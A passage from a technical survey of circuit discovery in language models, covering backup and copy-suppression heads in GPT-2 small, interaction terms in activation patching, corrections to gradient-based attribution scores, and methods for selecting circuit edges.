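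The negative name movers work this way, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues had shown in *Copy Suppression* (2023). They mainly studied L10H7. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, it lowers the logit of "love" after "All's fair in love and". An ablation that kept only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

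In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the negative heads partly suppress that prediction. When the name movers are ablated, the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation, then divided each head's change by the sum of all the changes. The negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. So about two fifths of the apparent backup came from weaker suppression, without any head taking over the name movers' work.

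The backup heads attend less to names that the name movers are copying, and more once the copying stops. It is less clear what triggers this change. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that represents "Mary" in the model's output from the input to these heads, most of the heads hardly changed.

It is also not known why models develop backup heads. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network. But McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup heads also move names on ordinary text. They suggest that many layers gradually refine the model's prediction, so a later head does whatever work an earlier one left undone. They also give evidence against this idea. For example, the model does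 not seem to compensate when induction heads or previous-token heads are removed.

Rushing and Nanda were not very worried that self-repair would mislead circuit discovery. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they expected important heads to stand out even after partial repair, and errors to occur mostly in borderline cases. Their expectation holds less well for the indirect-object circuit, where the strongest name mover loses most of its score.

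### Splitting a joint patch into its parts

In June 2026 Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, went back to this circuit with tools from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. For a single head they compare two numbers. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the head's denoising score, and the natural indirect effect (NIE) is its noising score. They differ by an interaction term,

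NIE = PIE + INT.

For two edges, the gap between the effects of removing and restoring one edge was its interaction with the other. INT is the same gap, but for one edge's interaction with the rest of the model.

When several heads are patched together, further terms appear. Let Y(C) be the logit difference when the heads in set C are corrupted in a clean run, so that Y(∅) is the clean result. The joint effect is

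Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ PIE + Σ INT + Σ xINT.

The first two sums have one term per head. The third has a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more heads, which for the 26 heads of the circuit means over 67 million terms. For a pair of heads A and B it is

xINT(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A,B) − Y(∅).

This is how much more removing A costs once B is already gone.

Suppose two partly redundant heads, A and B, carry all the information about the answer. The logit difference is 0 with neither head, 3 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 3.5 with both.

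| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE (restoring one head) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| INT | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| NIE (removing one head) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| xINT | | | +1.5 |
| Joint effect | | | 3.5 |

The denoising scores add up to 5, which is too much because they count the 1.5 that the heads share twice. The noising scores add up to 2, which is too little because they leave out the shared 1.5. INT subtracts the overlap once for each head, and xINT adds it back once: 5 − 3 + 1.5 = 3.5. Redundancy therefore makes INT negative and xINT positive. If the two heads were in series, so that each needed the other, both signs would be reversed.

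### The same sums in GPT-2 small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these quantities for every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using corrupted prompts in which three unrelated names replace the original ones. Some of their averages, in logits, are:

| Head | Class | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.82 | 0.38 | −0.44 |
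| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

The three name movers' denoising scores add up to 4.48, more than the 3.68 that the model loses when all 144 heads are corrupted, but their noising scores add up to 0.20. L9H6 has a negative noising score and ranks 142nd of the 144 heads. This agrees with the 2022 experiment, in which the circuit did better without that head.

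Switching to denoising scores introduces a different error. The 26 heads with the highest noising scores include all nine heads that detect the repeated name, but the 26 with the highest denoising scores include only one of them, L5H5. These heads work in series with later ones, so restoring one alone has almost no effect. These scores come from exact patching, so the failures don't come from the errors that gradient estimates make around the attention softmax.

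INT compares a head with the whole rest of the model, so a negative INT doesn't show that a head is a backup for the name movers in particular. L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 all have a negative INT, but their cross-interactions with the name movers as a group are at most 0.02 in size, so removing any of these heads has about the same effect whether or not the name movers are there. L10H2 has an INT close to zero, yet its removal effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are removed. With the same change, L11H2 goes from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The largest change among the heads discussed is in L10H7, from −1.25 to 0.27, which fits the copy-suppression account. Finding out which heads stand in for which still requires removing groups of heads.

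Knocking out the entire circuit gave a stranger result. Corrupting its 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The same order held on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. With the circuit and the remaining heads as the two groups, the decomposition is

4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68,

where 1.44 is the cost of corrupting only the heads outside the circuit and −2.52 is the cross-interaction. The outside heads help by 1.44 while the circuit works. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name by 1.08. Leaving more heads clean can therefore make the output worse, which is awkward for any selection method that assumes otherwise. It also complicates tests that delete a circuit and look for a collapse, since part of the drop here comes from heads that the circuit doesn't contain.

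The size of these interactions depends on the corruption. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that INT is bounded by the product of how far the corruption moves the head's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the head, and the largest curvature of the later computation over the region between the runs. If the later computation is linear there, INT is zero. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the noising and denoising rankings have a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation is 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it is 0.15.

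Closer prompts also have a drawback. With swapped names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by noising, presumably because both prompts contain a repeated name, so these heads' outputs differ less between them.

Interactions are also typically small in the artificial networks that researchers use to test discovery methods. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 programs compiled into transformers with Tracr. In 99 of them, INT was practically zero for every component and every input. A method can therefore do well on such networks without having been tested on backup heads.

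The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name was repeated and one for where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues altered each signal separately by patching in the heads' outputs on modified sentences. The logit difference was close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The formula's average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. The effects of two signals can therefore be nearly additive even when the effects of the heads that carry them are far from additive.

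### How common is redundancy?

Two other 2026 studies looked for redundancy in newer models and reached different results. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly score high on the same prompts. After "an", one group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, tried all 64 subsets of the six, and recorded the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction.

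The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed. Every neuron therefore looks dispensable when removed alone, though the six are far from equal. The strongest neuron by itself gives a divergence of 0.68, and adding one particular partner lowers it to 0.07. Without the strongest neuron, two others can still keep the divergence to about 0.2.

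By contrast, removing one particular neuron from a group of seven that copies names and terms from earlier in the text raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Scoring neurons by removing them one at a time would therefore easily identify this neuron. In both cases, the group had already passed tests of necessity and sufficiency on the prompts used. The results show how function is distributed among neurons in a successful group, but they don't measure the rate of redundancy across the whole model.

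Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup to an entire circuit. They studied whether a model expects a person or a thing after phrases such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". Using EAP-IG, they found circuits with at least 85% faithfulness in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They then deleted each circuit from the graph and ran the same discovery procedure on the rest. Across all four models, the best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.0004.

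Removing much less had nearly the same result. When Punzo and colleagues corrupted only the 20 highest-ranked edges and left everything else clean, faithfulness fell to between 0.01 and 0.06. A circuit drawn from the remaining edges could score much higher only if it left out edges that lowered faithfulness. In the rediscovery test, the best such circuits reached between 0.02 and 0.06.

This is good evidence that the task has no second, independent route that EAP-IG can find. Punzo and colleagues note that redundancy could still be present in a more spread-out form. The test would also have trouble finding backups like those in the indirect-object circuit. A backup name mover replaces only the last step and relies on the same S-inhibition heads as the name movers. When Wang and colleagues removed those four heads from their circuit, the circuit's logit difference fell to 0.24. The animacy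 circuits have a similar shared stage near the input, since the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block is among the highest-ranked edges. Deleting that connection disables any later backup that depends on it, so a search of the remaining graph would miss such backups.

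## Correcting the error in each score

Even exact patching can give important heads low scores, and gradient estimates add further errors. Several methods try to remove these added errors, so that each score approximates the true effect of patching one component or edge alone. How much this can improve a circuit depends on how much of the joint effect shows up when components or edges are patched one at a time.

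### Linear, diagonal and pair terms

Let M be the metric, and suppose that each of several components receives a shift δᵢ, its corrupted value minus its clean one. Expanding M to second order around the clean run gives

ΔM ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ·δᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ_{i<j} δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient with respect to component i, Hᵢᵢ contains the second derivatives with respect to that component alone, and Hᵢⱼ contains the mixed second derivatives for components i and j. Attribution patching, the version of EAP that scores whole components, estimates only the linear terms. The diagonal terms describe how a component's gradient changes as that component shifts, and the pair terms describe how it changes as another component shifts. If only component i moves, every other shift is zero, so even an exact measurement of its effect contains no pair terms.

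In the OR network, F = a + b − ab. In the clean state, where a = b = 1, both slopes are zero, and so are the second derivatives with respect to a alone and b alone. The mixed derivative is −1. Removing both edges shifts each by −1:

ΔF = 0 + 0 + (−1)(−1)(−1) = −1.

The pair term accounts for the whole loss. EAP's score of 0 for each edge is correct, because removing one edge changes nothing. In the AND network, the linear terms add up to −2, and a pair term of +1 brings the total to −1.

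A circuit with 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small leaves about 32,000 edges corrupted. The expansion then has about 32,000 diagonal terms and more than 500 million pair terms. Most of the pair terms are presumably close to zero, and some cancel, but single-edge scores don't show how large their sum is.

### Repairs for particular nonlinearities

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two reasons why attribution patching ranks some components far too low. One is saturated attention. Softmax turns a head's attention scores into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, small changes to a query or key barely change it, so the gradient is near zero even if the corrupted query would shift attention to another position. Their method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights for each patched query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for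 all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the metric directly, and later components subtract 0.9 in response. The true effect is 0.1, but if the response is overestimated by 10%, the estimated effect is only 0.01. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates.

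Kramár and colleagues also provide a statistical test for components that AtP* may have missed. The test patches random subsets of components and compares the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't. The difference is an unbiased estimate of the component's effect if effects add, but interactions can bias it. They also caution that self-repair lowers the exact effects that AtP* estimates.

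*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* finds similar compensation inside the softmax. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions with the same value, 1, and almost no weight to a third with the value 0. Suppressing one of the two attention scores moves its weight to the other position, and the output stays at 1. Only suppressing both moves the attention to the third position. This is an OR gate, and the gradient for attention score aⱼ vanishes:

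∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where z is the output logit, s are the attention weights and gₖ is the slope of z with respect to weight k. If the slopes are equal at all positions with substantial weight, almost nothing remains. The method, called GIM, recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This spreads the weight over more positions, so some of the differences survive.

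GIM changes two other parts of the backward pass. It holds LayerNorm's scale constant, which removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda measured. It also halves the gradient where two quantities multiply, such as a query and a key, because both may depend on the same component. For example, suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15. Setting the input to zero reduces their product from 180 to zero, but the gradient estimates a drop of 360 because it counts the 180 once through the query and again through the key.

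GIM estimates what happens when several attention scores change together, so its scores include some interactions that an exact single-edge score leaves out. But its corrections apply only within individual operations, so a backup head in another layer can still make the head it backs up look dispensable.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that divides the output among components by working backwards through the network. Its rules for transformers are equivalent to a backward pass that treats some quantities as constants, including LayerNorm's scale and the attention weights, which makes the estimates less noisy in deep networks. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the indirect-object task, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956, with no more passes than attribution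 patching needs. However, because the attention weights are held constant, the score misses any component that affects the output only by changing a later head's attention, which is mostly how the S-inhibition heads work. RelP is also the scoring rule that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested on Llama 3.1.

EAP-IG averages gradients along a straight path, and EAP-GP changes that path. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient for one edge on the indirect-object task was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. EAP-GP instead takes each step in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its corrupted output. With 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 small, EAP-GP's circuit for the task had a faithfulness of 80.1%, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. EAP-GP took almost five times as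 long to run as EAP-IG.

Flat stretches of the path waste some of the five sample points, but they aren't errors in themselves, because a stretch where the metric doesn't change should contribute nothing to the score. EAP-GP multiplies its average gradient by the full difference between the clean and corrupted messages, as if the path were straight. On a curved path this product is no longer the integral, so the scores need not add up to F(all) − F(∅). EAP-GP does improve faithfulness, but this doesn't show that each score is closer to the edge's own effect.

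### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. For MLP neurons across three model families, they found that the curvature of the final metric was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the scores with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving the scores uncorrected.

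Their correction adds the diagonal term for the whole network:

corrected score = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Calculating all of H would take far too much compute, but the formula only needs the product Hδ. One backward pass gives the gradient g, and a second differentiates g·δ to give Hδ. The size of the correction relative to the original estimate, |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|), also indicates how reliable the estimate is. A value near 1 means that the correction could double the estimate or cancel it.

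The remaining error is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how quickly the curvature changes along the patch. This error can still be too large when the shift δ is large, so a multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at each one. Each step's error bound is 1/K³ of the original, so the bound for all K steps together is 1/K² of the original. With five steps, the bound is 25 times smaller.

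Zhang and Wang tested this on the five heads with the largest true effects, expressing the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the error fell from 18.1% to 12.0% with one step and to 3.0% with five. In Pythia-410M, one step overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. Two methods that use more computation left similar errors in Pythia-410M, 17.6% from combining the estimates from 5, 10 and 20 steps and 18.5% from integrating each head's gradient over 35 points. Both methods should converge on the exact effect, so some of this error probably comes from something other than step size.

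The reliability score catches most bad estimates but also flags many good ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score already includes the size of the one-step correction, so flagging components saves work only when the correction takes several steps.

In GPT-2 small, the correction recovers an important head that attribution patching underestimates. L4H11, one of the early heads that help to detect the repeated name, has a true effect of 0.77, the seventh largest in the model, but attribution patching estimates 0.17 and ranks it 27th. The correction adds 0.23, which gives a reliability score of 1.32 and moves the head up to 12th. Of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, attribution patching found 19, all but L4H11, and the corrected scores found all 20.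 But the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of all 144 heads stayed at about 0.57.

These true effects are the effects of patching one head at a time, so even a ranking that recovers their order perfectly misses whatever exact patching misses. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that pair terms "affect aggregate circuit-level metrics but not per-component ranking", and say that measuring them would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products for n components. In principle about n products would be enough, because one product with a component's shift gives that component's pair terms with all the others. For the edges of GPT-2 small, that would still be 32,491 products per prompt.

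The diagonal terms are also hard to compute efficiently. Zhang and Wang describe computing one product for all components together and taking each component's correction from its part of the result. However, component i's part is δᵢᵀ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes its pair terms with every other component. For each edge, this adds −0.5 to a linear estimate of 0 in the OR network and +0.5 to an estimate of −1 in the AND network. Every edge in both networks then has an estimated loss of 0.5, the same tie that EAP-IG produces. Excluding the pair terms requires a separate product for each component, and each product takes at least as much computation as the forward pass that would measure that component's effect exactly.

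### Learning from a few exact measurements

Exact patching is practical for a small sample of components, and the sample may reveal errors that the other estimates share. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses this idea in a method called Guided-AP. For a single prompt, the method sorts the components by the size of their estimated effects, divides them into eight groups and samples evenly from all of them. It patches the sampled components exactly, then shifts the estimate for every unmeasured component by the median error. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

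The alternative is to spend the whole budget on the largest estimates and leave the others uncorrected. On the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP had a lower average error than this baseline at the same running time:

- 17% lower for identifying indirect objects
- 26% lower for completing facts
- 20% lower for subject-verb agreement

The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings.

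Reducing the average error does not necessarily change which components are selected for a circuit. Adding the same number to the estimate for every unmeasured component keeps those estimates in the same order. However, it can change how they rank against the measured components, and it can reorder them if selection uses absolute values. Guided-AP and the baseline both found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

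Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct average effects on new prompts. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this correction lowered the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52%, probably because the calibration prompts had exact measurements mainly for heads with large estimates.

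Guided-AP estimates isolated effects and their averages. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates of this kind do not guarantee a faithful circuit when many components change together.

### Circuits built from corrected scores

Accurate scores are still worth having. If the scores put L4H11 in 27th place, a top-k rule will leave it out of a 20-head circuit, and a more elaborate search over the same scores will have no reason to include it. Better scores have also led to better circuits. Zhang and Wang ran the MIB evaluation in six settings, using corrections computed separately for each edge, so their scores did not mix in pair terms. The multi-step correction used five steps. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better:

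| Model and task | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CPR, multi-step | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG | CMD, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
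| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

The multi-step correction beats EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in every setting except the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B. The one-step version has a lower CPR than EAP-IG in three of the six settings.

Exact single-edge scores don't always select better circuits than estimated scores do, which suggests that errors in the scores aren't the main obstacle. Mueller and colleagues report that circuits chosen by exact edge patching had a higher CPR than those chosen by EAP-IG on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small (2.30 against 1.85), but a lower CPR on both Qwen tasks (1.21 against 1.63 on indirect objects and 0.85 against 1.16 on multiple choice). The multi-step correction, which approximates the same single-edge effects, reached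 1.76 and 1.33 on the Qwen tasks. Unless the evaluations differed in some important way, its advantage over exact patching there can't come from measuring those effects more accurately.

GIM also shows that a method can select good circuits even when its scores are less accurate. Zhang and Wang found that its error on the five strongest heads was larger than that of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Yet *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* reports a CPR for GIM that is as high as that of the multi-step correction for GPT-2 small and higher in the other five settings, for example 2.47 against 1.33 on multiple choice in Qwen. The comparison is approximate because the two papers report somewhat different results for some of the same baselines. GIM's advantage is limited to CPR, since its CMD is only about as good as that of EAP-IG.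 It may therefore be better at separating helpful edges from harmful ones without matching the full model more closely.

Hanna and colleagues found something similar when they asked why EAP-IG often produces more faithful circuits than EAP. EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with those from exact patching, above 0.8 on every task, but their total error was not consistently lower. EAP's ranking of the edges was closer to the one from exact patching.

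One possible explanation is that an EAP-IG score includes a share of the edge's interactions. This makes the score a worse estimate of the edge's isolated effect, but perhaps a better predictor of what happens when a circuit leaves thousands of edges corrupted. None of these experiments isolates that cause. The GIM paper argues for estimating the joint effect when an intervention changes several interacting attention scores, and the individual effect otherwise. Because it is hard to trace which attention scores in later layers an early change will affect, GIM assumes that all the interacting scores change, an assumption the paper calls naive.

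## Choosing edges from fixed scores: top-k, greedy construction and integer programming

The simplest way to select edges by score is top-k, which keeps the k highest-scoring edges. Greedy construction builds a connected circuit backwards from the output, and integer programming finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. Comparing these methods on the same scores shows how much a better selection method can improve the circuit on its own.

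### Signed and absolute scores

Top-k selection can rank edges by their signed scores or by their absolute values, and the choice matters when some edges hurt the behaviour. Suppose four edges have scores of 5, −4, 2 and 1 and their effects add, so the full model's effect is 4. The two highest signed scores, 5 and 2, give a circuit with an effect of 7. The two scores with the largest absolute values, 5 and −4, give a circuit with an effect of 1. Neither ranking selects the pair closest to the full model, 2 and 1, which has an effect of 3.

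Mueller and colleagues use signed scores to build circuits for CPR, which rewards a strong effect, and absolute scores for CMD, which rewards a match with the full model. Hanna and colleagues always use absolute scores, because heads that lower the logit difference are part of what the model does. There is also a mathematical argument for absolute scores. If effects add, the gap between the circuit and the full model is the sum of the omitted scores, so its size is at most the sum of their absolute values. Keeping the edges with the largest absolute scores minimizes this upper limit, but the actual gap can be much smaller because omitted scores of opposite signs cancel.

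Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared the two rankings for attention heads on 15 combinations of model and task. They averaged faithfulness over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight, and capped it at 1. Signed scores did better with exact patching (0.59 against 0.50), EAP (0.53 against 0.43) and EAP-IG (0.48 against 0.44). The cap favours signed scores because it doesn't penalise circuits that overshoot the full model.

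Nikankin and colleagues noticed that ranking edges by absolute value can select too many negative edges. Their positive-negative ratio is a compromise between ranking by absolute value and ranking by signed score. It fills a fixed share r of the k places with the edges that have the highest positive scores, and the rest with the remaining edges that have the largest absolute values. With r = 0 this is top-k by absolute value, and with r = 1 it is top-k by signed score, as long as there are enough positive edges.

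### Building a connected circuit

Top-k selection can choose an edge into a head without choosing any edge out of it. The greedy construction of Hanna and colleagues avoids such dead ends by working back from the output:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the output node.
2. List all unused edges that lead into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the highest absolute score, along with the node it comes from.
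4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has k edges.

Every node now has a path to the output, but some may have no path from the input. A final pruning step repeatedly deletes nodes with no incoming or no outgoing edges until no such nodes remain. On subject-verb agreement, pruning cut a 1,000-edge EAP circuit to 807 edges and an EAP-IG circuit to 916. Building the circuit forwards from the input could instead leave nodes with no path to the output.

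Hanna and colleagues found that greedy circuits were more faithful than top-k circuits. Mueller and colleagues mostly used top-k. They needed greedy construction only for a method that normalises scores separately at each receiving node, which makes scores hard to compare across nodes. *MINAR* (2026), which studies networks trained to carry out algorithms, builds its circuits from complete paths between input and output, so they need no pruning.

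### The integer program

Nikankin and colleagues replaced the greedy construction with an integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are linear and the variables are whole numbers. Here every variable is 0 or 1. The variable x(e) is 1 if edge e is in the circuit, and y(v) is 1 if node v is. The program maximises

Σ a(e)·x(e),

where a(e) is the edge's score, subject to these constraints:

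- **Budget:** Σ x(e) ≤ k.
- **Endpoints:** y = 1 for the input and the output.
- **Nodes and edges:** x(e) ≤ y(u) and x(e) ≤ y(v) for every edge e from u to v, so an edge can be in the circuit only if both its nodes are.
- **Connectivity:** every node in the circuit except the input has at least one chosen incoming edge, and every node except the output has at least one chosen outgoing edge.

The graph has no cycles, so following chosen edges backwards from any node in the circuit ends at the input, and following them forwards ends at the output. Every chosen edge therefore lies on a complete path from input to output. An optional constraint requires at least r·k of the chosen edges to have positive scores.

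Top-k selection finds the set of k edges with the highest total score. The integer program finds the connected circuit with the highest total score, if the solver runs to completion. The greedy construction is fast but guarantees neither, because it can miss a high-scoring edge that lies behind a low-scoring one. Hanna and colleagues suspected that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Nikankin and colleagues report that their program scales poorly with the number of edges.

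The connectivity constraint is also weak. A single incoming edge satisfies it, even if that edge carries only a head's query and everything the head copies is still corrupted.

A small network shows what can go wrong. The input feeds two heads, A and B. Head A sends its output only to the logits. Head B sends its output to the logits and to eight other heads, which pass it on. Every component is linear, A's route contributes 0.3, and each of B's nine routes contributes 0.1, so the full effect is 1.2. Exact noising gives both of A's edges a score of 0.3. The edge from the input to B scores 0.9, because all nine routes depend on it, but each edge out of B scores only 0.1. With a budget of two edges, the procedures choose as follows:

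| Procedure | Chosen edges | Total score | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | input → B and one of A's edges | 1.2 | 0 |
| Greedy | input → A, A → logits | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Integer program | input → B, B → logits | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The integer program solves its problem correctly, but its circuit has only a third of the greedy circuit's effect. B's incoming edge has an effect of 0.9 only if all nine outgoing edges carry clean messages, and the circuit has room for only one of them. The scores contain no estimation error, so scoring single edges more accurately would not help.

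### How far the total can mislead

A high total is useful if it is a good enough estimate of the joint effect. Let P(S) = F(∅) + Σ a(e) be the effect that signed scores predict for a set S, and suppose that P(S) differs from F(S) by at most ε for every set that the procedure may choose. If Ŝ has the highest predicted effect and S* the highest actual effect, then

F(Ŝ) ≥ P(Ŝ) − ε ≥ P(S*) − ε ≥ F(S*) − 2ε.

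The first and last steps use the error limit, and the middle one holds because no allowed set has a higher prediction than Ŝ. The chosen circuit is therefore within 2ε of the best one. If a greedy search finds a set whose total is g below the highest, its circuit is within 2ε + g of the best one. An exact solver removes g but leaves 2ε, so it is mainly worth running when g is large compared with ε.

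In practice ε is unknown, because it is the largest error over too many sets to check. Running the model on the chosen circuit measures the error for that circuit, but the scores may still greatly underestimate a better circuit. The bound also doesn't apply to absolute scores, because their sum doesn't estimate F.

Redundancy can make ε large. Suppose edges a and b are duplicates that contribute 0.6 whether one or both are restored, and edge c adds 0.4. Restoring each edge alone gives scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. With a budget of two, top-k chooses a and b, with a predicted effect of 1.2 and an actual effect of 0.6. Choosing a and c would have given 1.0. If each edge is a complete route from input to output, the connectivity constraint excludes no pair, so the integer program also chooses a and b. Here ε is 0.6, so the bound on the loss is 1.2, while the actual loss is 0.4.

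The name movers in GPT-2 small resemble these duplicates, since their denoising scores add up to more than the whole model's effect. Noising scores can instead understate their effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, so a ranking by noising would put the backups above the name movers.

With enough integration steps, EAP-IG would split the duplicates' 0.6 evenly. The scores would be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and top-k would correctly choose c and one duplicate. But if the duplicates together contribute 0.9, they score 0.45 each and top-k chooses both. The prediction of 0.9 for this circuit is right, but a and c together would give 1.3, so an accurate prediction for the chosen circuit is not evidence that it is the best one.

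### What the integer program achieved

Nikankin and colleagues compared the greedy construction and the integer program on EAP-IG scores from GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering easy science questions. Not every model ran on every task, which left six settings. Their validation results, with lower CMD and higher CPR being better, were:

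| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, program | CPR, greedy | CPR, program | CPR, greedy with bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.041 | 0.037 | 2.930 | 2.915 | 3.187 |
| Qwen-2.5, indirect object | 0.025 | 0.024 | 2.255 | 2.193 | 2.620 |
| Gemma-2, indirect object | 0.056 | 0.065 | 5.441 | 5.349 | 5.609 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.135 | 1.242 | 1.384 | 1.255 |
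| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.125 | 1.822 | 1.824 | 1.914 |
| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 0.042 | 0.048 | 1.922 | 1.920 | 1.985 |

By itself, the integer program beat the greedy construction in three of six settings on CMD and two of six on CPR, about what one would expect if the choice between them made no difference. Its largest gain, on multiple choice in Qwen, is one of the least certain because the validation set for that task has only 50 questions. The greedy baseline's CPR in that setting fell from 1.24 on the validation set to 1.06 on the test set, a drop larger than the program's gain of 0.14.

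For CMD on the test sets, Nikankin and colleagues combined the program with the positive-negative ratio. For CPR, they combined it with bootstrapping, which filters out unstable scores. Each combination beat the greedy baseline in four of six settings. Most of the differences were small, such as a CMD of 0.0294 against 0.0308 for GPT-2 small. The largest gain in CPR, from 2.27 to 2.51, was on the indirect-object task in Qwen. The program was probably not responsible for this gain, because on the validation set bootstrapping alone raised the CPR in that setting to 2.62, and adding the program lowered it to 2.59.

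The positive-negative ratio also had mixed results. With the greedy construction, it improved CMD in three of six settings. For GPT-2 small, it reduced CMD from 0.041 to 0.022, compared with 0.037 for the integer program. With the integer program, the ratio made a difference in only two settings, both in Gemma. Nikankin and colleagues chose the ratio separately for each model and task, and list this extra tuning as a limitation.

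The code may have applied a different ratio constraint from the one printed in the paper. As printed, a low ratio is a weak constraint, so low ratios should give the results closest to those of the program without a ratio. But in the published figures, the results match the unconstrained ones at ratios of 0.6 and above.

### Imperfect scores or interaction?

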